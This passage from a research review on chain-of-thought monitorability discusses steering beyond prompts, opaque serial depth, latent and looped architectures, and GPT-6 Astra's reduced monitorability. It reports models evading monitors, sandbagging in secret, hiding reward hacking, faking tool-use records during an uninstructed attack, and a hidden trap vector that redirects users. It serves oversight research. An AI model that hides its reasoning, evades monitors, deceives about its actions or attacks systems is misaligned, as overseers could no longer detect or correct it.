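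This control weakened with repetition, and by the third additional loop accuracy had fallen to 56.3% for single steps and 23.6% for double steps. The maps also seem to select from what the model has already learned, because changing the supervision during training changed which moves they could produce. This kind of edit may therefore be unable to add skills that the trained model lacks.

### Internal states that no prompt produces

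By editing activations, an operator can put a model into states that users cannot reach through prompts. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation, except in cases with probability zero. Prompts are too few to reach every internal state, so the map from prompts to activations is not surjective.

The simplest case is a steering vector v drawn at random from a continuous range. Suppose one prompt produces the activation r and another produces r′. Adding v to r gives r′ only if v equals r′ − r. There are only countably many prompts, and so countably many such differences. The probability that v equals any of them is zero, so the steered activation is almost surely one that no prompt produces.

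Researchers compute real steering vectors from the model's own activations, so the vectors are not random. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat the squared distance between the steered activation and r′ as a function of the model's weights. For transformers with smooth activation functions, this function is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing, for every pair of prompts, one choice of weights that makes the distance nonzero.

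A model with random starting weights therefore avoids an exact match with probability one. Mishra and colleagues extend this conclusion to trained models using an earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues that training does not make different prompts produce the same activations.

The theorem requires at least two examples on each side of the contrast. With one on each side, v would be r′ − r for those two prompts, and adding it to r would give r′ exactly. A further theorem shows that even if a vector is chosen to make the steered activation match another prompt's at one position, the two activations almost surely differ at the next.

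The proof for random vectors applies equally to recurrent and state-space models at the first position edited, so it does not show that transformers are easier or harder to steer than other designs. The result also concerns only exact equality, so it sets no minimum distance between steered activations and those that prompts produce. Real models store activations with limited precision, which the proof does not cover, although experiments with a model compressed to 4-bit numbers gave similar results.

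Mishra and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1b with two steering vectors, one that suppressed refusals and one that gave the model an evil persona. They then tried to recover a prompt from the activations with Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, which tests every token in the vocabulary at each position. This worked for unsteered activations but always failed at the first token for steered ones. When they chose the nearest token at each position instead, they usually recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it as it would without steering.

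That search considers only prompts of the same length, so the researchers also put up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before a new request. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than without any examples. The prompt and the steering vector produced similar behaviour through different internal states.

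The theorem therefore leaves open that a prompt may produce the same behaviour as steering, since many different activations can lead to the same words. But success with one method is poor evidence that the other will work. In a test with 572 harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 3.8% without intervention, 92.8% when its reply had to begin with the word "Here", and 99.0% under activation steering. For a version with additional adversarial training, the figures were 0%, 0% and 91.0%.

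Forcing the first word is only one attack, and other prompts might succeed against the retrained version. The researchers measured compliance by searching replies for certain phrases, which can count a useless answer as a success. Even so, the two Llama models have the same architecture and respond almost equally to activation steering, but very differently to the forced word. A comparison of architectures that tested only activation steering would not have shown that difference.

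## How much computation an architecture hides between readable steps

A language model that writes out its reasoning also computes between words, and an overseer who reads only the text can't see that computation. The more sequential steps the model can carry out between words, the less it has to write down. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of sequential computation without a human-readable intermediate step. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines this measure and calculates bounds on it for real models.

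The measure counts only steps that must run one after another, because the many multiplications a transformer does in parallel for each token can't replace a chain in which each step needs the previous result. Complexity theorists widely believe that an ordinary computer can solve some problems reasonably fast, including certain planning problems, that no shallow parallel computation of practical size can solve. A model with little hidden depth can solve large cases of such problems only by writing intermediate results as text, where a monitor can read them.

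### Counting steps in a circuit

The number of layers measures depth only roughly, because an attention layer performs more sequential steps than a simple layer, and it is unclear whether the rescaling between layers counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use *circuit depth* instead. A circuit represents a calculation as gates, each of which combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to an output. Adding eight numbers takes a depth of 3, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one. Adding n numbers takes a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

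Many circuits can compute the same function. A network's depth is the depth of the shallowest one whose size grows at most polynomially with the number of weights. Without that size limit, even a very deep network would count as shallow, because a giant table could store the output for every possible input. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible, so the researchers use the depth of the circuit that the network's own program describes as an upper bound.

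Someone also has to mark which values in the circuit are readable. For an ordinary language model, these are the tokens of the prompt and the reply. The algorithm starts at each readable value and traces back through everything that value depends on, stopping wherever it reaches another readable value. It adds up the depth of the operations along each path, and the largest total is the bound.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds them (2) and applies ReLU (1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them, for a depth of 3. The network's total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

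If an overseer could read the first hidden layer, the longest unreadable stretch would run from that layer to the output, and the opaque serial depth would fall to 7. Width affects this depth much less than the number of layers does. If no hidden layer were readable and each had 1,024 units instead of four, the depth would be 2 + 12 + 11 = 25.

### Bounds for the Gemma 3 models

The same method gives the following bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open transformers from Google. Each bound is for the longest text the model accepts.

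| Model | Layers | Maximum tokens | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 32,000 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 128,000 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 128,000 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 128,000 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Most of the depth comes from long sums and routine operations. In Gemma 3 1B, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the last 512 tokens, and each of these adds 169 to the depth. Attention accounts for 71 of that, the block that processes each token separately for 28, and four rescaling steps for 68. A depth of 4,490 therefore does not mean 4,490 steps of reasoning.

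Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates a bound on depth from a model's code in seconds. It misses some shortcuts and overestimates the hand-calculated depths by about 28%. It gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B and 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts transformer that uses about 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters on each token. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than *dense* models, which use every parameter on every token.

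The comparison is loose because the mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and its figure assumes 512 tokens, whereas Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers and its figure assumes 128,000 tokens. Scaling Gemma's figure down to 28 layers gives about 6,600, so the number of layers accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap. Text length explains little of the rest, since by the hand calculation, cutting Gemma's text to 512 tokens would reduce its depth by only 128. A real difference is still plausible because experts run in parallel, which lets a developer enlarge a model by adding experts instead of layers.

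### How depth grows

Constants such as the computation needed for rescaling matter less when comparing whole architectures, because the growth rates differ so much. L is the number of layers, D is the length of the vectors and T is the number of tokens. For latent reasoning, T_cot is the number of vectors the model feeds back. The example uses L = 50, D = 2¹³, T = 2¹⁷ and T_cot = 10,000, with base-2 logarithms and all constants dropped.

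| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | L(log T + log D) | about 1,500 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | about 1.7 million |
| Latent chain of thought | L T_cot (log T + log D) | about 15 million |
| Text diffusion, if its intermediate tokens are readable | one pass through the network | about 1,500 |
| Persistent memory that nobody can read | no bound | none |

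In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and sideways from earlier tokens, but it can return to the first layer only as a token. Each layer sums over the D entries of a vector and over the T tokens of the text, which adds a depth of about log D + log T. In a recurrent network, a hidden path can climb at most L layers and move along at most T tokens, and each move adds a depth of about log D. Latent reasoning sends the last layer's result back to the first layer without producing a token, so each vector fed back adds the depth of another full pass.

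Doubling the text to 2¹⁸ tokens raises the transformer's figure from 1,500 to 1,550 and the recurrent network's from 1.7 million to 3.4 million. If a memory stores activations between conversations, the hidden computation has no bound in terms of L, D and T, because the model can read an entry, process it further and write it back each time it runs.

Looped models fall in between. Repeating the whole stack k times multiplies the depth by k, so the depth is still limited. But MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, points out that one way of saving memory removes this limit. Suppose a model repeats its core ten times per token but keeps only five sets of keys and values. The sixth repetition then overwrites what the first one stored, so the next token's first repetition can read the results of the previous token's sixth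 and build on them. Each token can lengthen the hidden path by about five repetitions. After 1,000 tokens the path could be about 5,000 repetitions long, even if no single token gets more than ten and the text in between is meaningless filler. A wider dispute about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra includes whether anything like this happens in that model.

### Why a linear recurrence can be shallow

The growth rate for recurrent networks assumes that the calculation for each token has to wait for the previous one. With a linear rule it doesn't. If

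hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + xₜ,

two successive steps combine into a single step of the same form:

hₜ₊₁ = (aₜ₊₁aₜ)hₜ₋₁ + (aₜ₊₁xₜ + xₜ₊₁).

Suppose every a is 0.5 and the inputs are 4, 2, 1 and 3. One processor combines the first two steps into h₂ = 0.25h₀ + 4 while another combines the last two into h₄ = 0.25h₂ + 3.5. Combining these results gives h₄ = 0.0625h₀ + 4.5, so the four steps take two rounds. For 131,072 tokens, 17 rounds give the final state, and a second sweep of similar length fills in all the intermediate states. Computer scientists call this procedure a *parallel scan*.

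Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, used a parallel scan to speed up the training of recurrent networks. The scan was up to about 40 times as fast as step-by-step calculation on sequences of 65,536 tokens, but far slower on sequences of 16, where overhead dominates. They restricted the update rule to one decay factor per coordinate, because combining steps with full matrices requires multiplying the matrices together, and that extra computation can cancel the speedup. They also note that the nonlinear depth of such a network is its number of layers, rather than the length of the text.

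Many state-space models fit this pattern. In Mamba-2, the fading factor and the input term don't depend on the old state, so each layer can calculate them for all tokens at once and then run the scan. Ignoring constants, the depth grows as L(log T + log D), as in a transformer, which gives about 1,500 in the example instead of 1.7 million. This holds even when the model writes a reply one token at a time, because opaque serial depth is a property of the function from readable tokens to the next token. A shallow circuit can compute that function even if the hardware uses more sequential steps.

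The shortcut fails for a rule such as hₜ = tanh(aₜhₜ₋₁ + xₜ), because applying the rule twice does not give a function of the same form. Two steps could still be combined if each were written as a table listing the new state for every possible old one, but a state of 8,192 16-bit numbers has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible values, so nobody could build the table.

In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved that any linear recurrent network can be computed by circuits only slightly deeper than those for a transformer. They estimated that the circuits would be about 3 times as deep for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens. A nonlinear network whose precision grows with the logarithm of the text length probably needs circuits with depth proportional to the square of that logarithm, which makes them 16 to 20 times as deep as a transformer's at these lengths. A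 nonlinear network that calculates with many more digits probably needs more depth than any fixed power of the logarithm.

The word "probably" is needed because the theorems rest on unproved conjectures, such as that some problems solvable in polynomial time have no shallow circuits. The theorems also treat the size of the state as fixed while the text grows, so the depth they allow a nonlinear network is much less than (L + T) log D. Merrill and colleagues mention a further exception for nonlinear systems that are predictable, roughly those in which nearby states do not drift apart. An earlier method finds all the states of such a system in about log² T steps by repeatedly solving linear approximations. A trained nonlinear network could be one of these systems, in which case its depth need not grow in proportion to the text's length.

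Being shallow limits what a network can do. Merrill and colleagues trained several models to follow arrows through a graph from a starting node and report whether they lead to a target. All did well on graphs of up to 100 nodes, the sizes used in training. On graphs of up to 300 nodes, a nonlinear recurrent network stayed almost perfect, while a transformer, Mamba and two other linear recurrent models became much less accurate. Those models would have to write down their progress to follow a long enough path reliably, and a monitor could then read it.

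### DiffusionGemma between its passes

How much computation a text diffusion model hides depends mostly on whether an overseer can read what passes from one revision of the draft to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a model that Google DeepMind adapted from Gemma 4 26B A4B, an ordinary left-to-right model. DiffusionGemma starts with 256 random tokens and revises them all in up to 48 passes. For longer replies, it appends the finished draft to the prompt and starts another.

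Each pass sends the next one a vector for every position, along with the tokens. If the model assigns a probability of 60% to "cat" and 40% to "dog" at some position, the vector is 0.6 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.4 times the vector for "dog". In practice the sum includes every token in the vocabulary, so the model can carry several candidates forward without showing them in the draft.

| Model | Upper bound on depth | Relative to Gemma 4 26B A4B |
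|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between passes readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between passes unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes that DiffusionGemma runs all 48 passes. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it about seven to ten times as deep as Gemma 4. The first row also complicates the earlier conclusion about mixture-of-experts models, because the same program gave a lower figure, 13,750, for the dense Gemma 4 31B than for Gemma 4 26B A4B, which is a mixture-of-experts model.

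Engels and colleagues tested which of the two DiffusionGemma rows is closer to the truth by removing most of the information from the vectors. At each position, they kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and spread the remaining probability evenly over all the others. Average scores on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall, and keeping the eight most likely tokens worked equally well. The model's ordinary performance on these tests therefore doesn't depend on whatever else the vectors contain.

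Engels and colleagues then examined the surviving tokens in replies to 800 real user prompts. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens, even in the first passes, matched or resembled the word that ended up at that position or within ten positions of it, so most were early guesses at the final text. When the researchers kept the top eight tokens instead, many in the late passes had no clear connection to the text. These may be noise, since by then the first choice has nearly all the probability, but the researchers could not rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

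Reading the intermediate values alone does not explain how the model got from one to the next. DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning. It first favoured 9, then filled in the reasoning further along and went back to change the answer to 8. In another test, it had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, replacing any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". In some runs, it wrote the 3, used it to work out the later terms, and only then replaced it. The 3 used in the calculation therefore appears in the earlier drafts but not in the finished text.

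Monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma's text as with Gemma 4's on a published set of monitorability tests, excluding six datasets on which one of the models did not show enough of the behaviour in question. DiffusionGemma's replies ran over many drafts, and from one draft to the next it reasons from left to right like any other model. Engels and colleagues therefore warn that reasoning within a single draft could be harder to monitor. They also attribute part of the result to a design choice, mixing word vectors, which keeps the hidden state close to words. A model that passed on unrestricted vectors, or one with much more reinforcement learning, might be far less readable.

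### A fixed rule for what counts as readable

The result can differ by a factor of more than 25 depending on a judgement, so developers could choose whichever answer suits them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. The first is to test whether people or monitors can answer questions about the computation from the values alone. The second is to ask whether training pushed those values towards human language and whether anything else pushed them away from it. People could still dispute the answer either way gives, and the first is possible only once the model exists.

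Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that anyone who knows a model's design and training plan can apply before training starts. Their organisation, Redwood Research, works on AI safety. Under their rule, a value counts as a readable break in the computation only if it is *natural-language-rooted*, which requires that

- pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images;
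- nobody has since added outputs that pretraining gave no meaning, such as new code tokens or mixtures of words;
- nobody has changed the model so that it uses the outputs as a different kind of data.

Training also must not send gradients back through the value, because they would adjust it to suit the next stage of computation instead of a human reader. The longest path between such values is the model's *natural-language-rooted depth*, which the paper shortens to NLS depth.

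The rule excludes some designs that superficially work in text. Suppose a developer translates a model's activations into long passages of prose, uses a second translator to recover the activations from the prose, and repeats this at every step. Each intermediate is in English, but the system works like one that feeds back vectors, because training rewards accurate encoding of the activations in the prose. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count this system as deep.

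Their classification of other designs differs in places from that of Brown-Cohen and colleagues:

| Design | Effect on natural-language-rooted depth |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought that reinforcement learning has made garbled | none |
| Diffusion that passes on only tokens, as in Dream-7B | none |
| Mamba | moderate increase |
| The same layers repeated k times | multiplied by up to k |
| Reasoning in newly invented tokens | multiplied by the number of reasoning steps |
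| DiffusionGemma | large increase |
| Updating the weights while answering | large increase |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard a probability-weighted mixture of words as still readable, because it consists of known tokens and ordinary training produced it. Sheffield and colleagues disagree, because no such mixture occurs in human text. DiffusionGemma's vectors are mixtures of this kind. Sheffield and colleagues expect methods for interpreting such vectors to become less effective as models grow, but the tests on DiffusionGemma are better evidence of whether that model hides much reasoning, because they measured the model itself. The fixed rule is more useful for a design that nobody has trained yet.

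The two groups also count gates differently. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to apply any function to two 32-bit numbers, and they cap the circuit at 10²⁶ gates. They run the rescaling steps alongside other operations where possible and merge successive operations into one gate. This reduces the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954, although the model is the same. Depths are therefore comparable only if the same method produced them. For a standard transformer, their count comes to roughly

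L(4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. The earlier example, with 50 layers, gives 4,300 once the constants are included, and 10,000 steps of latent reasoning would raise that to 43 million.

Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among open-weight models that reason in text. The depths of the leading companies' closed models are not public. Depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token, so doubling it takes about 16 times as many active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year and developers divide it between model size and data as they have in the past, depth would grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. A switch to latent reasoning with 1,000 steps would multiply depth by 1,000, as much as about 35 years of that growth.

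### What a depth figure leaves open

A low bound limits how much sequential reasoning a model can hide, but a model with a high bound may not be hiding any. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, runs two repetitive normalisation procedures in each of its 61 layers. Each has a depth of about 100, for a total of about 12,200. But each procedure takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't be carrying out a plan. Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting high score a flaw in their definition. They suggest that developers could justify exceptions for such procedures by disclosing how much computation each one does and how many learned weights it uses.

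A low figure also doesn't mean that the written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer. A model could write a plausible explanation that had no influence on its answer, or use ordinary words as a private code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can in principle hide information in text undetectably. They describe one check, which is to replace a chain of thought with a paraphrase. If performance drops, the model may have relied on something in the text other than its ordinary meaning, though a drop can also have other causes, such as unfamiliar wording.

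Natural-language-rooted depth is deliberately defined without regard to whether the text is legible. If reinforcement learning turns a model's reasoning into gibberish, the depth stays the same, because the tokens and the circuit are the same. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring legible text but decided against it, because developers might then train the reasoning to look clean, which could make it less truthful. They intend depth to complement direct tests of monitorability, not replace them.

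The measure also captures only the longest path of sequential steps, not the total amount of computation. A single pass over a long text does an enormous amount of unreadable computation in parallel, but its depth is a few thousand. If many deeply recurrent copies of a model exchanged activations instead of words, the total hidden computation would grow with the number of copies, while the longest path might hardly change. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the largest amount of computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

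How reassuring a small depth is also depends on the task. Sheffield and colleagues have in mind long schemes, such as secretly setting up an unauthorised copy of a model, which seem to require making and revising a plan. Inserting a single bad line of code or giving a biased answer takes much less sequential thought, so a shallow model could do either without writing anything revealing.

### Depth and observability

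Observability, meaning whether an observer can recover a system's state at all, is a separate question from how many steps produced that state. The state-space layer described earlier is unobservable when two of its coordinates fade at the same rate, even though its depth grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The network of two tanh units described earlier is observable to anyone who can choose its inputs, although the bound on its depth rises with every step.

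Hidden prompts can make a model harder to observe without adding any depth. Liu and colleagues trained a hidden vector to act as a delayed trap in LLaMA-2-7B. When a user asked whether large language models are dangerous, the reply opened with the same sentence as it did without the trap, then directed the user to a link instead of continuing the explanation. Training such a vector took less than ten minutes on graphics cards that were already old. A reader could not have detected the trap from the text until the link appeared, even though the model generated every word with an ordinary transformer pass.

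Liu and colleagues also tested a hidden vector that the model updates as it writes by mixing the word vectors of its most likely next tokens, nearly the same construction as in DiffusionGemma. They varied the mixture from 1 to 20 tokens and checked whether they could tell the number from the text. The largest group of settings that produced identical text made up about 80% of all settings in GPT-2 and 30% in LLaMA-2-7B.

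Engels and colleagues could be more optimistic about DiffusionGemma because they read the mixtures themselves, which someone with only the finished text cannot do. An operator with that access can easily recover the state of even a latent reasoner by recording every vector the model feeds back. But the opaque serial depth stays just as high until someone can work out what the vectors mean.

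## What happened to monitoring when architectures changed

In 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations jointly warned that new architectures could prevent overseers from seeing a model's reasoning. A year later, journalists reported that OpenAI had moved towards such an architecture with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's own tests showed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's researchers attribute this mostly to something other than the architecture, although the architecture may appear to be the cause.

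### The 2025 warning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on hard enough tasks, because long tasks require storing intermediate results and a transformer can send those back to its first layer only as tokens. It adds that people can understand the chain of thought by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words in their reasoning much as people do. The paper calls this combination the *externalized reasoning property*.

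Monitoring works partly because models sometimes need to think out loud, and partly because they tend to do so even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing it, which is easy for a monitor to catch. Training can remove this tendency without any change in architecture, but the need weakens only when a model becomes able to do more reasoning between words. Korbak and colleagues consider it unclear how much of monitoring's success so far came from each.

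Even necessity ensures only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and the incriminating part could still stay in the activations.

The paper lists several ways monitorability could decline. Much larger-scale reinforcement learning might make the reasoning drift away from readable English. Developers might reward reasoning for being short or looking harmless, which could make it less faithful. Models that reason in a continuous latent space might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. Only the last of these involves the architecture, so a fall in monitorability is not by itself evidence that a developer has changed the architecture.

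### What the press reported about Astra and what OpenAI confirmed

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began to release Astra, the news site *The Information* published an article about the model's design. An anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development said that it used recurrent depth, according to Hashim (2026), *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* Researchers call reasoning "neuralese" when it is in a form that people can't reliably read.

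Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Astra is hard to monitor*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his argument at length. Greenblatt thought that Astra's recurrence was probably limited. He was more worried that OpenAI would extend it until a model reasoned almost entirely in its activations.

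In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Greenblatt helped investigate, and the investigators relied heavily on the models' chains of thought. The models had faked some records of their own tool use. Greenblatt argued that with extensive hidden reasoning, they could have constructed a detailed false account that neither the reasoning nor the earlier records would have exposed.

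Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper, replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 dates from 2023, before models were trained to reason at length in text.

Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, thinks Astra very likely has loops, but points out that ordinary extra layers would fit Pachocki's statement equally well. Looping adds depth just as extra layers do. The open model Nanbeige4.2-3B, for example, runs its 22 transformer blocks twice, so it is as deep as a model with 44 separate blocks but stores the weights of only 22. Similarly, Astra could run a stack as deep as GPT-4's twice, or a stack half as deep four times.

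| Statement about Astra | Who made it |
|---|---|
| It is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor | OpenAI, in the model's system card |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki |
| It uses recurrent depth | An anonymous source; Pachocki did not deny it |
| OpenAI deliberately limited the recurrence | OpenAI researchers, as the magazine *Fortune* reported |
| The architecture did not cause the decline in monitorability | OpenAI researchers, as their current belief |

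*AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, *Fortune*, 2026) comes closest to confirming the loops. Kahn also found that several experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies could adopt the technique and take it further.

Pachocki's figure is reassuring, but nobody outside OpenAI can convert it into an absolute number because GPT-4's depth is not public. He also didn't specify whether it covers the computation for one token or for a whole text. This would matter if Astra's repetitions shared a key-value cache in the way MBaert described, but nothing public suggests that they do. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the model's two passes, but this made the model worse, so they released a version with separate caches.

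The *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026), published that same month, shows what the critics feared. It passes the final hidden state from each token to the next, through both the prompt and the reply. If the recurrent part has L blocks, the hidden path after t tokens is tL blocks long. With 24 blocks and 10,000 tokens, that is 240,000 blocks in a row with no readable break, compared with 44 in Nanbeige. Zhang notes that gains in reasoning have not yet been established.

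### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI states in Astra's system card, the safety report it published with the model, that monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol and that Astra has more control over its chain of thought. The tests used a monitor given only the chain of thought, one given only the actions and outputs, and a full-context monitor given everything. OpenAI scored each by its recall, the share of misconduct it detected.

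Astra writes less reasoning than earlier models, so a monitor has less to examine. The paper *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. But shorter reasoning can't fully explain Astra's lower monitorability. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card reports lower full-context monitorability for Astra than for Sol "across most output token lengths", so Astra was usually harder to monitor even when the two models wrote similar amounts.

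The change in control was larger. Researchers measure control by giving a model a problem and a rule about its reasoning, such as thinking through a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". In tests by Lee, He and colleagues, reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such rules in 2.7% of its chains of thought but in 61.9% of its final answers. OpenAI, which collaborated on the study, said a low score is good news because a model that can reshape its reasoning when it knows about a monitor could make its developer overestimate how safe it is.

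*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the corresponding results from the system card, for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra also used this control against monitors in some tests. When the prompt mentioned a monitor and the task involved misconduct, it shortened its reasoning disproportionately and sometimes escaped detection. When OpenAI explicitly told Astra to underperform in secret, it could do so without alerting a monitor that read its chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this without being told to, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

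Monitors that saw only the actions worked better on Astra than on earlier models. When researchers told Astra to solve a hidden mathematics problem alongside its main task, a full-context monitor looking for such problems found them every time. OpenAI infers that Astra can't conceal complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and that evasion may therefore be largely limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning.

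The LessWrong post objects that this inference is too strong, because the written reasoning needed for a harmful task may look harmless. A conspirator who knows that the police will read their notebook can still use it for train times and prices. The objection is sound for a monitor that reads only the text. A monitor that also has access to the actions is more likely to identify what the reasoning was for, which is a reason to monitor both.

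### Architecture compared with other causes

Tomek Korbak, lead author on the 2025 paper, worked at OpenAI when Astra came out. He attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture or to direct training pressure on the chain of thought. According to the LessWrong post, capability gains probably don't explain the whole decline, because it was much larger than expected from earlier trends and Astra's design had changed at the same time.

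In November, OpenAI published a broader investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). It studied two proxies for monitorability: what a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control one. These correspond fairly closely to the two reasons in the 2025 paper. A model that can solve harder problems without writing has less need to write out its reasoning, and a model that can control its chain of thought can leave out reasoning it would otherwise reveal.

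| Proxy | What the study found to raise it |
|---|---|
| Ability without written reasoning | Lower perplexity after pretraining; some architectural changes |
| Control over written reasoning | Reinforcement learning; training data that models generated |

Architecture is therefore one of two causes for the first proxy and is not listed as a cause of the second. Wang, Low and colleagues call both proxies imperfect but conclude that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models get more intelligent.

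A perplexity of 8 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. One plausible reason lower perplexity brings more silent ability is that people often write down results without the steps that led to them. A model that predicts such results well has to carry out some of those steps within a single pass. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that silent ability rises as perplexity falls, and adds that designs such as looped transformers can increase it further.

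Pachocki wrote in September that monitoring was getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". If better pretraining alone makes models less dependent on written reasoning, monitoring would get harder even if every developer kept the ordinary transformer. But his company's study also found that some architectural changes make monitoring harder. To find out how much Astra's design contributed, OpenAI would have to train a version without the reported loops on the same data and compare the two.

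The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. Lee and colleagues found that more of it made models worse at controlling their chains of thought. But according to Korbak, Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened in earlier models. Pachocki has suggested that control increased there because models now reason during conversations with people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line between text that training shapes and text that it leaves alone.

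A Google experiment shows that training can make a model less likely to mention its cheating even when the architecture stays the same. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run, Google's researchers made the reward depend partly on the model's visible reasoning. Words related to cheating became 61% less common, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheats the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheats about as often as before.

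Small amounts of training pressure on chains of thought may have little effect on monitorability. OpenAI accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Training can also improve monitorability. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an additional training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. They measure this by *mutual information*, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. For a model that answers yes or no equally often, the mutual information is one bit if the reasoning always shows which answer is coming, and zero if the reasoning reads the same either way.

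The reward involves no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, for instance because training had compressed it or had taught the model to evade a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three, and none needed a new architecture. However, the method works on what a model writes, so if a model no longer needs to write, the method probably can't restore that need.

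### The British measurements

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. Its researchers reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

One test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier solved problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes.

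If Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's, depth alone probably doesn't explain a jump this large. Astra more likely makes better use of the steps it has, which fits the finding about pretraining. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how minutes of human effort translate into sequential steps. AISI, which tested Astra before its release, also cautioned that some of the problems might have been in the model's training data, which would inflate the score.

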